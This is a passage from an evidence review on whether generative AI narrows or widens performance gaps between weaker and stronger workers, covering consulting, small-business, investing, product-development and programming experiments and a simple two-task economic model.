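The gap closed almost completely where people could hand in the AI's draft unchanged, or where anyone could see whether it was good enough. Noy and Zhang's participants wrote generic pieces in their own line of work. Cruces and colleagues gave the assistant the whole report, so it had all the information it needed for a good answer. An article plan at IG followed a template, so a developer could check its headings and keywords against that. The finished article had no template, so its writer had to decide sentence by sentence what would hold a reader's interest, and people who didn't know the subject could not tell good advice from bad.

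These experiments used different models, tasks and definitions of a weak worker, so comparisons between them prove little. Comparisons within each experiment are better evidence, because the same people used the same tool for both planning and writing at IG, and for both contracts and memos in Minnesota. The memo results fit the explanation less well than the results for the IG articles do. The strong students did not come out ahead on the memo, though they should have been able to correct GPT-4's draft if subject knowledge were all that mattered. The draft may have been so poor that correcting it was no easier than starting again. A weak worker therefore catches up only if the model's draft is useful and the worker either can judge it or does not need to.

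Better models will change which tasks meet this condition. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit they found to move, and IG's tool dates from around 2024. A current model might write an investment article that a developer could publish without edits. The measured gap would then close, but only because the developer contributed little, as happened with Noy and Zhang's writers. In 2023, Noy and Zhang used programming to show how this could affect wages. If only experts can proofread what the model produces, they reasoned, experts become more productive while remaining scarce, and their pay could rise. If basic knowledge is enough, far more people can do the job, and pay could fall even as output grows.

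For now, employers who want people to work outside their specialty have to decide what to teach them. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) recommends training workers both to use AI tools and to assess them critically. At IG, the technology specialists were already good with AI tools but could not assess a marketing article, so Candelon and Bojinov would prioritize subject knowledge. Olga Pirog, who used to run data and AI at IG, told Harvard Business Review that novices should spend less time writing drafts and more time learning what makes writing good. But she also said that nobody develops taste or judgment without doing the work, and she worries that companies which hire only experts to edit AI output will have no one to replace them. Her two points are compatible only if novices can learn to judge a draft after writing far fewer of their own, which none of these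 experiments tested.

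## Consulting, business advice and debate, 2023 to 2026: gaps that narrowed and gaps that widened

A poor writer who gets a good draft from AI can hand it in unchanged. The experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also tested what happens when the AI's answer is persuasive but wrong. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues designed it with senior people at the firm. They released a working paper in September 2023 and published the final version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in the journal *Organization Science* in 2026.

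### Two tasks for 758 consultants

The consultants were early in their careers at a firm that hires about one in a hundred applicants, so even the weaker ones were very able. Each first did a task without AI and was then randomly assigned to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Both GPT-4 groups used the April 2023 version, then the most capable model available. The consultants had reason to try hard, because the bottom 5 percent lost a form of recognition that counts toward annual bonuses.

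For 385 of the consultants, the main task was to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The task had 18 steps, such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 gave good answers to simple prompts on this kind of work. The other 373 had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with people at the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers adjusted the case over several rounds of pretests so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless a person guided it.

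| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe task: spread of quality (SD, in points) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Shoe task: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, GPT-4 raised quality by 30 percent, or 34 percent with the prompt training. Correcting for spelling and grammar mistakes hardly changed these gains. Product-design students who knew footwear later regraded all 18 steps and found slightly larger gains. But when design students judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was 12 to 14 percent, so GPT-4 may have helped more with developing ideas than with coming up with them.

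The 2023 working paper reported gains of about 43 percent for the weaker half and 17 percent for the stronger half, compared with the 31 and 11 percent in Harvard Business School's recent summary. Both pairs of figures show the ratio between the two halves narrowing, and both probably include some regression to the mean.

The marks as a whole did not move closer together, though. Their spread was 0.45 points without AI and 0.52 to 0.61 with it, roughly a tenth of the average mark in every group. The spread should have shrunk if GPT-4 had only pulled weaker consultants up toward stronger ones. GPT-4 seems to have made old differences between consultants matter less while creating new ones, perhaps because some people used it better than others. Employers would then still see both good and bad work, but sometimes from different people than they expected.

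Almost everyone who had GPT-4 in the experiment used it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that when people can choose whether to use AI, early users are disproportionately men and people who are confident with technology. A tool that narrows the gap when everyone uses it could therefore still widen gaps in a real office.

### What went wrong on the brand case

On the brand case, 15.5 percent of answers were wrong without AI, compared with about 35 percent in the two groups with it. BCG uses similar cases in job interviews, so even the consultants who over-relied on GPT-4 had presumably solved such problems alone to be hired.

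Their managers might not have noticed the mistakes either. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the coherence of wrong answers written without AI at 5.3 points on average, and rated wrong answers written with GPT-4 about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher.

The prompt training seems to have made over-reliance worse. The 11-point difference between the two groups with GPT-4 is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce one that large about 8 times in 100. But the trained group also finished nearly five minutes sooner, which suggests they checked less. The training may have given them more confidence in GPT-4, or helped them get a finished-looking answer faster. The same training slightly improved the shoe plans, so a firm that tried it only on that task would have judged it a success.

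Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI does well a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks in the same project can seem equally hard to a consultant but fall on opposite sides of it. The brand case shows that crossing the frontier unknowingly can hurt performance, but not how often this happens, because it was a single case that the researchers had adjusted until GPT-4 did poorly on it. The paper compares the upper and lower halves only on the shoe task. On the brand case, consultants who had solved the earlier practice case were about 11 points more likely to be right, and those with a year or less at BCG were about 12 points less likely. These figures combine people with and without GPT-4, so they show that skill helped, but not that it protected anyone from the model's mistake.

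A leading model of late 2026 would almost certainly pick the right brand, because the case has one correct answer and the spreadsheet and interviews contain everything needed to find it. The paper also cites basic math as surprisingly hard for some language models, which is no longer true of the best ones. Repeating the experiment would require a harder case, and consultants would probably find it harder to spot the mistake in a case that a current model gets wrong. The experiment also measured only what the consultants produced on the day, whereas a later BCG trial on data-science tasks tested what people could do afterwards without the AI.

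### An AI mentor for small businesses in Kenya

BCG's consultants knew which question to answer, but a shop owner has to decide what the problem is and pays for bad advice with their own money. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 business owners in Kenya through online advertisements in 2023. The owners were 26 years old on average, and slightly more than half had finished college. Two-thirds sold food or clothes or worked in farming. Of the 640, 322 were randomly assigned to receive an AI assistant for about two and a half months, and the other 318 received links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization.

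The assistant was GPT-4 on WhatsApp, with instructions to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs who have little money. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the entrepreneur could reply with a number to hear more about one. The researchers warned the entrepreneurs that some advice might be wrong or unhelpful, and taught them to describe their farm or shop in detail instead of just asking how to make more money.

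On average, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on revenue and profit. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports opposite effects on weaker and stronger businesses. Among owners whose businesses had been below the median before the trial, those with the assistant did nearly 10 percent worse than those without it. Above the median, those with the assistant may have done over 15 percent better. If both estimates are right, the gap widened in absolute terms, and the ratio of stronger to weaker businesses' performance grew by more than a quarter. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because the researchers sorted the control group the same way.

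The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones. If the assistant had no effect on stronger businesses, chance would still produce a gain as large as their 15 percent about 7 times in 100. The researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, presents the gain without this caution. It also says the assistant led to a decline in weaker owners' revenue and profit. These owners did worse than similar owners without the assistant, but their profits may not have fallen. Average monthly profit rose during the study from about 19,600 to 25,800 Kenyan shillings, by similar amounts with and without the assistant.

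### Same advice, different choices

The weaker and stronger owners used the assistant in much the same way. The median weaker owner sent nine messages and the median stronger owner sent eight, and each received 15 suggestions. They asked about similar topics and got similar answers. According to Otis and colleagues, they differed in which suggestions they acted on. Everyone received some generic advice, such as to lower prices or advertise, and some ideas better suited to their business. Weaker owners were more likely to follow the generic advice, which cost them money without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger owners chose ideas more specific to their business. For example, the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner bought a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

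The owners' descriptions of what they had changed partly support this account. Among weaker owners without the assistant, 41 percent mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points. It had no clear effect on the share among stronger owners. Stronger owners who had the assistant were about 10 percentage points more likely to mention it among their changes. They also used more unusual words, such as "detergent" or "headphones", which suggests that their changes were more specific.

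But stronger owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising 55 percent of the time, slightly more than weaker owners did with it. The assistant seems to have led weaker owners to do what stronger ones were already doing, so discounts and advertising cannot be bad for business in general. They may do more damage where margins are thin, or stronger owners may know better which products to discount. The survey answers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

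Otis and colleagues sorted owners by revenue and profit and did not measure their judgment directly. The owner of a more profitable business may have better judgment, but may also have more cash to carry out a good idea. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* adds that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes, and the same presumably applies to the poorest businesses within Kenya. Study co-author David Holtz prefers the judgment explanation. He told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access", meaning expertise in running a business. Owners who already used ChatGPT every week did not clearly gain more or less than the others, so experience with AI seems to have mattered less.

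It is unclear how many owners had that experience. According to the study's appendix, 36 percent used ChatGPT at least weekly, but the researchers wrote in a magazine article that 80 percent had never used any generative AI tool. These figures cannot both be right. If the appendix is correct, some of the control group probably got advice from ChatGPT too, and the true effects of AI advice may be larger than the trial found.

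A current model would give more detailed advice than GPT-4 did in 2023, and would probably raise the effect of a discount on the owner's margin sooner. But the assistant had only what owners typed, and no model can work out whether a price cut will be profitable at a particular food stall without its costs. The researchers therefore suggest giving the assistant data on the business and adding warnings about tactics that destroy margins. Holtz also cites some evidence that human coaches can help people choose among an AI's suggestions. A coach would supply the judgment that weaker owners lack, but would cost far more than the assistant, which Holtz estimates at a few dollars per person.

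### Investors and debaters

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, group ten studies of generative AI by whether the output gap between strong and weak workers narrowed or widened. It narrowed in seven, including those on support agents, writers, lawyers and consultants, and widened in three, including the Kenyan trial. They use the list to introduce a formal model of why the direction varies.

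One of the two is an investment study, *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality*, which Alex Kim and four colleagues released in December 2024. According to LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarize earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors. GPT-4o wrote two summaries of each call, one for people who know little about finance and one for people with college-level knowledge and experience buying stocks. Participants were randomly assigned to receive one of the summaries or the full transcript. They then predicted whether the company's earnings would rise or fall in the next year, and divided an imaginary $1,000 among two similar companies and cash.

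Sophisticated investors made forecasts that were 18 percent more accurate with a summary matched to their knowledge than with the transcript, while other investors' forecasts were 7 percent more accurate. If the sophisticated investors were at least as accurate to begin with, the gap widened in both relative and absolute terms. According to a TechCrunch report cited by MIT News, people who used the summaries also earned higher returns than those who didn't.

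The widening may come partly from the summaries themselves. Novices got a simpler text, and GPT-4o may have removed details that would have improved their forecasts. In Kenya, everyone had the same assistant and received similar advice, so that result is better evidence that the user makes the difference. The calls date from 2010 to 2022, so GPT-4o may also have learned during training how some of these companies did afterward, although the transcripts were anonymous. Current models could write better summaries for both groups, but no model will always get this task right, because next year's earnings also depend on events that nobody can foresee.

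In the debating trial, Roldán-Monés tested 129 undergraduates in a competition of three or four rounds of short, one-on-one debates. Some could prepare with ChatGPT (GPT-4). According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, these students were 9 percent more likely to win, but this could easily be chance, and only the top performers benefited. Students with ChatGPT also felt less short of time, so it probably made preparation easier. But a student still has to choose among the arguments, deliver them and answer unexpected points from an opponent. A newer model would prepare better material, but the student would still have to do the rest.

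Splitting 129 students by skill and by access to ChatGPT leaves small groups, so this result needs to be replicated. Debate results also measure something different from the other studies, because one side can win only if the other loses. If strong debaters improve, weak ones lose more often even if they argue just as well as before.

In these trials, as in the Kenyan one, the investor, debater or shop owner had to turn the AI's text into a decision or a performance, whereas Noy and Zhang's writers could submit ChatGPT's press release as it stood. That fits the idea that AI helps stronger performers more when its output still needs judgment. But three trials are not many, and the brand case at BCG also required judgment yet gave no evidence that stronger performers gained more.

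*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely cited 2024 paper, reported that an AI tool for finding new materials helped top scientists a lot and weaker ones little. MIT, where its author was a doctoral student, disowned the paper in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the paper cannot be used as evidence that AI widens skill gaps.

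### Procter & Gamble: the line between specialisms

Workers also differ in what they know, and AI can reduce that difference without making anyone better than their colleagues. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment run between May and July 2024 with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, some in research and development and others in commercial roles. In a one-day online workshop, they developed ideas for real problems in their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. They were randomly assigned to work either alone or in a pair with one person from each of the two groups, and either with or without AI. Those with AI received an hour of training and used a tool that ran on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o for the July participants.

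Expert graders rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI or worked in pairs. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 SD higher, individuals with AI 0.37 SD and pairs with AI 0.39 SD. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, but length probably does not explain the result. Among proposals written without AI, longer ones did not get better marks.

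Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff proposed ideas about the market. With AI, graders gave both groups' proposals similar ratings for how technical they were, and the more technical proposals scored neither better nor worse than the others. When pairs worked without AI, their proposals clustered at the technical or the commercial end, probably because one partner's view had prevailed. With AI, more of the pairs' proposals fell in between.

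The researchers conclude that AI helped people think beyond their own field, but the proposals may resemble each other simply because they were mostly the model's text. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposal. Some may have guided the model carefully with their own expertise, as the researchers point out. Even so, the experiment does not show that a chemist learned anything about marketing. A test without AI a week later, on a new problem, would have helped to settle this.

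In the same experiment, people who rarely developed new products, working alone with AI, matched pairs without AI that included someone who did this work regularly. But there was hardly any gap for AI to narrow. Among people working alone without AI, those who regularly developed products scored only 0.02 SD higher than those who rarely did. AI raised the scores of the regulars by 0.43 SD and those of the others by 0.32 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is better evidence about the value of a second opinion, from a colleague or a model, than about the value of experience.

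The workshop also tested judgment directly, because each person or pair wrote down five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose the graders' top-rated idea about half the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. Random picks would do so 20 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the AI may have been too approving, or that people knew ideas less well when they had not thought of them alone. The participants may not have asked the AI to help with the choice, so the result does not show that GPT-4 was a bad judge of ideas. The ideas people chose with AI were still better on average than those chosen without it, because the lists they chose from were better.

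## Programming, 2022 to 2026: from code completion to coding agents

A computer can check part of a programmer's work by running it, whereas human graders had to judge the ideas at Procter & Gamble. Programmers also leave detailed records of what they changed and when, so their output is easier to count than a consultant's. Their AI tools have changed a lot since 2022. GitHub Copilot, the tool in the early trials, suggested the next lines of code as the programmer typed. Coding agents, which spread during 2025, take an instruction in plain language, edit several files, run the program and try to fix whatever fails.

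### One small program, then three companies

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers in May and June 2022 to write a small web server in JavaScript, and gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot. The program had to pass twelve automatic tests, and people who finished sooner earned more. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it. Copilot cut the time by 55.8 percent, although with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 21 to 89 percent.

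The less experienced freelancers seem to have gained more. With each additional year of experience, the time saved shrank by about eight minutes, though chance alone would produce a trend that strong about 6 times in 100. The task also suited Copilot unusually well. Its training data probably contained many similar programs, and the server did not have to fit into a larger system. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

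*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three trials in which 4,867 developers took part while doing their ordinary jobs. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers first and to the others weeks or months later. The main outcome was the number of completed pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review before the changes go into the product. Developers who used Copilot completed about 26 percent more of them per week.

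The margin of error on the combined gain runs from about 6 to 46 percent. It is wide because output varies a lot from week to week and many developers ignored the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. On its own, neither the Accenture trial nor the manufacturer's showed a clear effect on pull requests. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after a large layoff. That trial's very rough estimate was a 39 percent fall in pull requests, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21 percent.

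Only Microsoft supplied the data needed to compare junior and senior developers. These are the estimated gains in pull requests among developers who used Copilot:

| Microsoft developers grouped by | Lower group | Higher group | Chance of a difference this large if there were none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | 39% | 13% | 21 in 100 |
| Job level | 40% | 7% | 13 in 100 |
| Pull requests before the trial | 33% | 24% | 65 in 100 |

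In all three comparisons, the estimated gain is larger for the lower group, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The comparisons are also not independent, because many of the same people are in the lower group each time. Cui and colleagues found a clearer difference when they compared everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. The offer raised juniors' output by 13 percent and lowered seniors' by 8 percent, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. Juniors were somewhat more likely to use the tool, which explains part of the difference but not the fall in seniors' output, since an offer they ignored should not have slowed them down. Juniors probably did gain more, but it is unclear from the trial whether seniors gained anything.

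It is also unclear whether the performance gap narrowed. Senior people at Microsoft spend more of their time managing others, so a low count of pull requests does not mean low skill. Grouping people by their earlier output avoids this problem. If the estimates are right, the ratio between the more productive half's output and the other half's narrowed. The difference in the number of pull requests would still have widened if the more productive half had been completing more than about 1.4 times as many as the other half, which is almost certain because output varies so much.

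### Sixteen maintainers who believed they were faster

The freelancers had started with an almost empty project. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested AI with programmers who knew their code very well. They recruited 16 developers who help maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

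Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Defining the tasks in advance matters because a developer with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into three pull requests, which would inflate other measures. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in the first half of 2025.

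Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take long, so they misjudged the AI's effect rather than the work itself. The freelancers in 2022 had underestimated their gain, guessing 35 percent when it was measured at 56 percent, so self-assessment is a doubtful way to decide who works well with AI.

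Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Developers also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, such as why an odd-looking piece of code has to stay. Their expertise seems to have limited how much AI could help, because they were already fast and much of its output did not meet the project's standards. Becker and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to establish any one cause.

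Lack of practice with Cursor is another possible cause. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that the one participant who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours before the study worked 38 percent faster with AI. But this is a single case, and developers with some earlier experience of Cursor slowed down about as much as those without. Nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours.

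The trial included no novices, so it did not measure a performance gap between novices and experts. Its tasks, tools and projects also differed from those in the Copilot trials, so comparing them does not prove that AI helps juniors and slows experts, as people sometimes claim. AI might have slowed a newcomer to one of these million-line projects even more.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

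METR called these data unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured, and that developers were getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems likely, but METR bases this view partly on interviews with developers, whose estimates were badly wrong in the first study.

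*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large contrast. If half of all the relevant work was missing from the experiment and resembled the most favorable cases in the data, the overall speedup would be about 20 percent, though TFD offers this figure only as a rough exercise.

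The missing developers matter even more for the question of who gains, because the people most likely to stay away expected the most from AI, and nobody knows whether they were mostly beginners or veterans. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where the first study had suggested AI would help more. Their estimated gain was still smaller than the returning developers', but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be chance.

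### Do agents favor experienced developers?

Programmers who use agents type less and spend more effort describing the job and judging the result. Suproteem Sarkar, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, studied how tens of thousands of Cursor users adapted. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Schulz on Cursor's own website, reports that junior developers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. An additional standard deviation of experience raised acceptance of the agent's code by about 6 percent. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that experienced developers also planned more often before asking for code, and that people who planned first accepted more of the agent's code.

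Developers can accept an agent's code without gaining from it. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may give better instructions, be more confident in checking the result, or have better-defined tasks. Only the first two would mean that their skill makes the agent more useful. Sarkar also found that, after the agent became Cursor's default, companies using Cursor merged 39 percent more pull requests compared with companies that were not using it, and had to undo no larger a share of them. The summary gives this result only for whole companies, without separating junior and senior staff. Companies that bought Cursor may also have been growing faster than the others.

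*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) did compare output by experience, using public code on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects are kept. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in the programming language Python, using human code, most of it from 2018, before capable coding models existed, and AI-written versions of the same functions. In the first version of the paper, they found that newcomers to GitHub used AI more than veterans did, and expected this to narrow the productivity gap if nothing else differed.

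In the version published in *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026) split the effect by seniority. They compared each developer's number of commits, or saved sets of changes to a project, in quarters with more and less AI-written code. For the average developer, going from no AI to having it write 29 percent of functions, the American average at the end of 2024, was associated with 3.6 percent more commits. Senior developers made 6.2 percent more, while early-career developers showed no significant change. Yet AI wrote 37 percent of the newest users' code, compared with 27 percent of the most experienced users'. Senior developers, but not juniors, also began to combine software libraries in new ways, a sign that they were moving into unfamiliar kinds of work.

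Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers understand AI-written code and notice its mistakes more quickly, but the study did not test this. Its estimates are also correlations, and a developer might, for example, use more AI in a busy quarter. The classifier might make more errors on novices' code, which could hide a real gain. Failing to find an effect among juniors also does not establish that there is none.

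Seniors gained more in this study, while juniors gained more in the Copilot trials, probably because the measures and settings differed. Microsoft's juniors worked on tasks that their employer had judged suitable for them and had colleagues to review the result, whereas many developers on GitHub choose their own tasks. Agents cannot explain the difference, because the study and the trials overlap in time and mostly concern earlier tools, and the study's data end in December 2024, before agents became common.

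The gains have probably moved toward experienced developers to some extent, but the evidence is thin. Among Sarkar's users, experienced people accept more of an agent's work, and the GitHub data show that they produced more with earlier tools. None of the randomized trials compares what juniors and seniors gain from agents. A survey that ran from June to September 2026 does not provide that comparison either. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 programmers how their work differs with and without AI. Those with at least five years' experience reported larger changes, but in things such as deep focus and control over the code. Losing some of either may make the work less pleasant without making anyone less productive.

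### German apprentices beyond their training

*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, a German trial released by Brosch, Langer and colleagues in October 2026, found that beginners could use ChatGPT effectively on work they had never learned to do. This suggests that agents and chatbots don't favor only experienced people. The trial tested 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools. Some, chosen at random, received a ChatGPT Pro account, while the rest worked without the internet, as apprentices do in their exams. Everyone did one task from the curriculum and two designed to go beyond it, which required the skills of a junior software or network engineer.

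AI raised the apprentices' scores by 44 percentage points on the task from the curriculum and by 26 to 31 points on the two harder tasks. These gains roughly doubled their scores. Some of the improvement came from apprentices who would otherwise have handed in nothing, but those who did submit an answer also scored higher with AI.

The apprentices then answered four questions about each task without AI. Those who had used AI understood the material at least as well as the others, and better on several tasks. By contrast, programmers who handed all the coding to AI while learning a new code library learned less. Like the Argentine trial, the apprentice trial tested people only right after each task.

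The apprentices were more like IG's marketing specialists than its data scientists, because they had not trained for the harder tasks but knew the field well enough to recognize a sensible answer. That may be why they did so well. The comparison also favored AI, because the apprentices without ChatGPT could not search the web, as a working technician could. No experienced engineers took part, so the trial cannot show how much of the gap between them and the apprentices AI closed.

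Among the apprentices, gains did not vary systematically with earlier schooling. If more and less educated apprentices gained the same number of points, the difference between their scores stayed the same and only the ratio narrowed. Apprentices whose self-rated ability to use AI was above the median generally gained more, but in Kenya, regular users of ChatGPT had not clearly gained more than other business owners. The tasks may explain the difference, since a well-written prompt can produce most of a correct network configuration but cannot reveal a food stall's profit margin.

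### Who does the reviewing

Unlike an answer to a school task, code submitted to a software project creates work for someone else, who has to review it, merge it and keep it working. AI has made it easy to submit a lot of code. Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, examined 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people had made with coding agents on public GitHub projects. They split these people into a more experienced half and a less experienced half.

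Pull requests from the less experienced half changed about 1.5 times as many files and drew 4.5 times as many review comments, or roughly three times as many per file. Maintainers were 31 percent less likely to accept them, and the accepted ones took five times as long to merge. In one case, an author's new feature for collecting user feedback did not fit the project's privacy rules. An experienced member would probably have known those rules, but the author had to learn them from reviewers.

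The study isolates inexperience less well than these figures suggest. Asdaque and colleagues measured experience by commits per year on GitHub, so a veteran who works mostly on private company code counts as a novice. The more active half may also include many people who approve changes to their own projects, which would make their pull requests look quick and uncontroversial. They treat the longer wait as reviewing time, but a request can sit unread for days. Some categories also had very low baselines. For routine maintenance, requests averaged 0.86 comments for the less experienced and 0.13 for the others.

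The study doesn't compare these pull requests with ones written without AI, and maintainers accepted more work from experienced contributors long before coding agents existed. It therefore shows that AI has not removed the need for experienced reviewers, but it doesn't show that AI has made novices' contributions worse. Even if each contribution needs no more review than before, maintainers have more to review when novices can produce more of them.

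Company data also suggest that code review has become a bottleneck. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites records from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual output had risen by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had all grown several times faster. The records do not separate junior from senior developers, and companies that adopted AI quickly may have changed in other ways.

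The gains shrink as studies follow code closer to a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the gain fell to 30 percent at a later stage. The study also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app stores, but no increase in total app use. Mert Demirer, who worked on this study and on the Copilot trials, told MIT Sloan that companies still organize software work as they did before AI and should move people to merging, releasing and maintaining code.

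Maintenance problems can take months to appear. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) notes that earlier research found short-term gains in speed but also more technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder). Monthly figures can therefore make a developer who takes such shortcuts look more productive than the colleague who later has to repair them.

This is why what a study counts affects who appears to gain. Beginners do very well when it counts separate tasks with clear answers, such as a small web server or a school exercise, because AI can supply most of the answer and nobody has to maintain the code afterward. A merged pull request is a stricter measure, since a colleague has approved it. But when a junior's code passes only after a senior has found its mistakes, the junior gets credit for a result that depended partly on the senior's judgment. Extra reviewing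 might explain why output fell among the senior developers who were offered Copilot at Microsoft, although Cui and colleagues did not test this.

These studies don't reliably compare juniors and seniors on whole systems that have to keep working. To do that, researchers would have to subtract the time spent reviewing and later repairing each change from the output of the person who submitted it.

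## Why the results differ: models of tasks, skill and checking

A coding agent can write most of a junior programmer's code without improving the junior's judgment about whether the code is good. Many jobs combine tasks that AI may do well with others it may do badly. Benzell and Myers built their model to study how AI changes the performance gap in such jobs.

### A job with two tasks

In the simplest version, a worker has a skill level in each of two tasks, and output is the square root of the product of the two levels. Skill in one task is therefore worth more to someone who is also good at the other. AI can do one of the tasks at level A, and workers hand that task over whenever A is higher than their own skill at it.

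Suppose a strong worker has a skill of 4 in task 1 and 8 in task 2, while a weak worker has 1 and 2. Task 1 might be drafting a contract, and task 2 working out what the client needs. If AI does only task 1, the results are as follows:

| AI's level at task 1 | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.66 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
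| 9 | 8.49 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 16 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 2 |

Until the AI passes level 4, only the weak worker benefits from it, so the gap narrows. Above that level, both workers use it and are equally good at task 1. The strong worker is still four times as good at task 2 and so produces twice as much overall. Each further improvement in the AI raises both outputs by the same percentage, so the ratio stays at 2 while the difference grows. With the same workers, an experiment using a mediocre model would find a narrower gap than before, while one using an excellent model could find a wider gap.

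Benzell and Myers find that inequality, measured by the difference, can fall and then rise again. Whether the ratio also rises again depends on how much one task limits the other. If output equals the lower of the two skills, because a contract is only as good as its worst part, the ratio in this example falls from 4 to 2 and is back at 4 once the AI reaches level 8.

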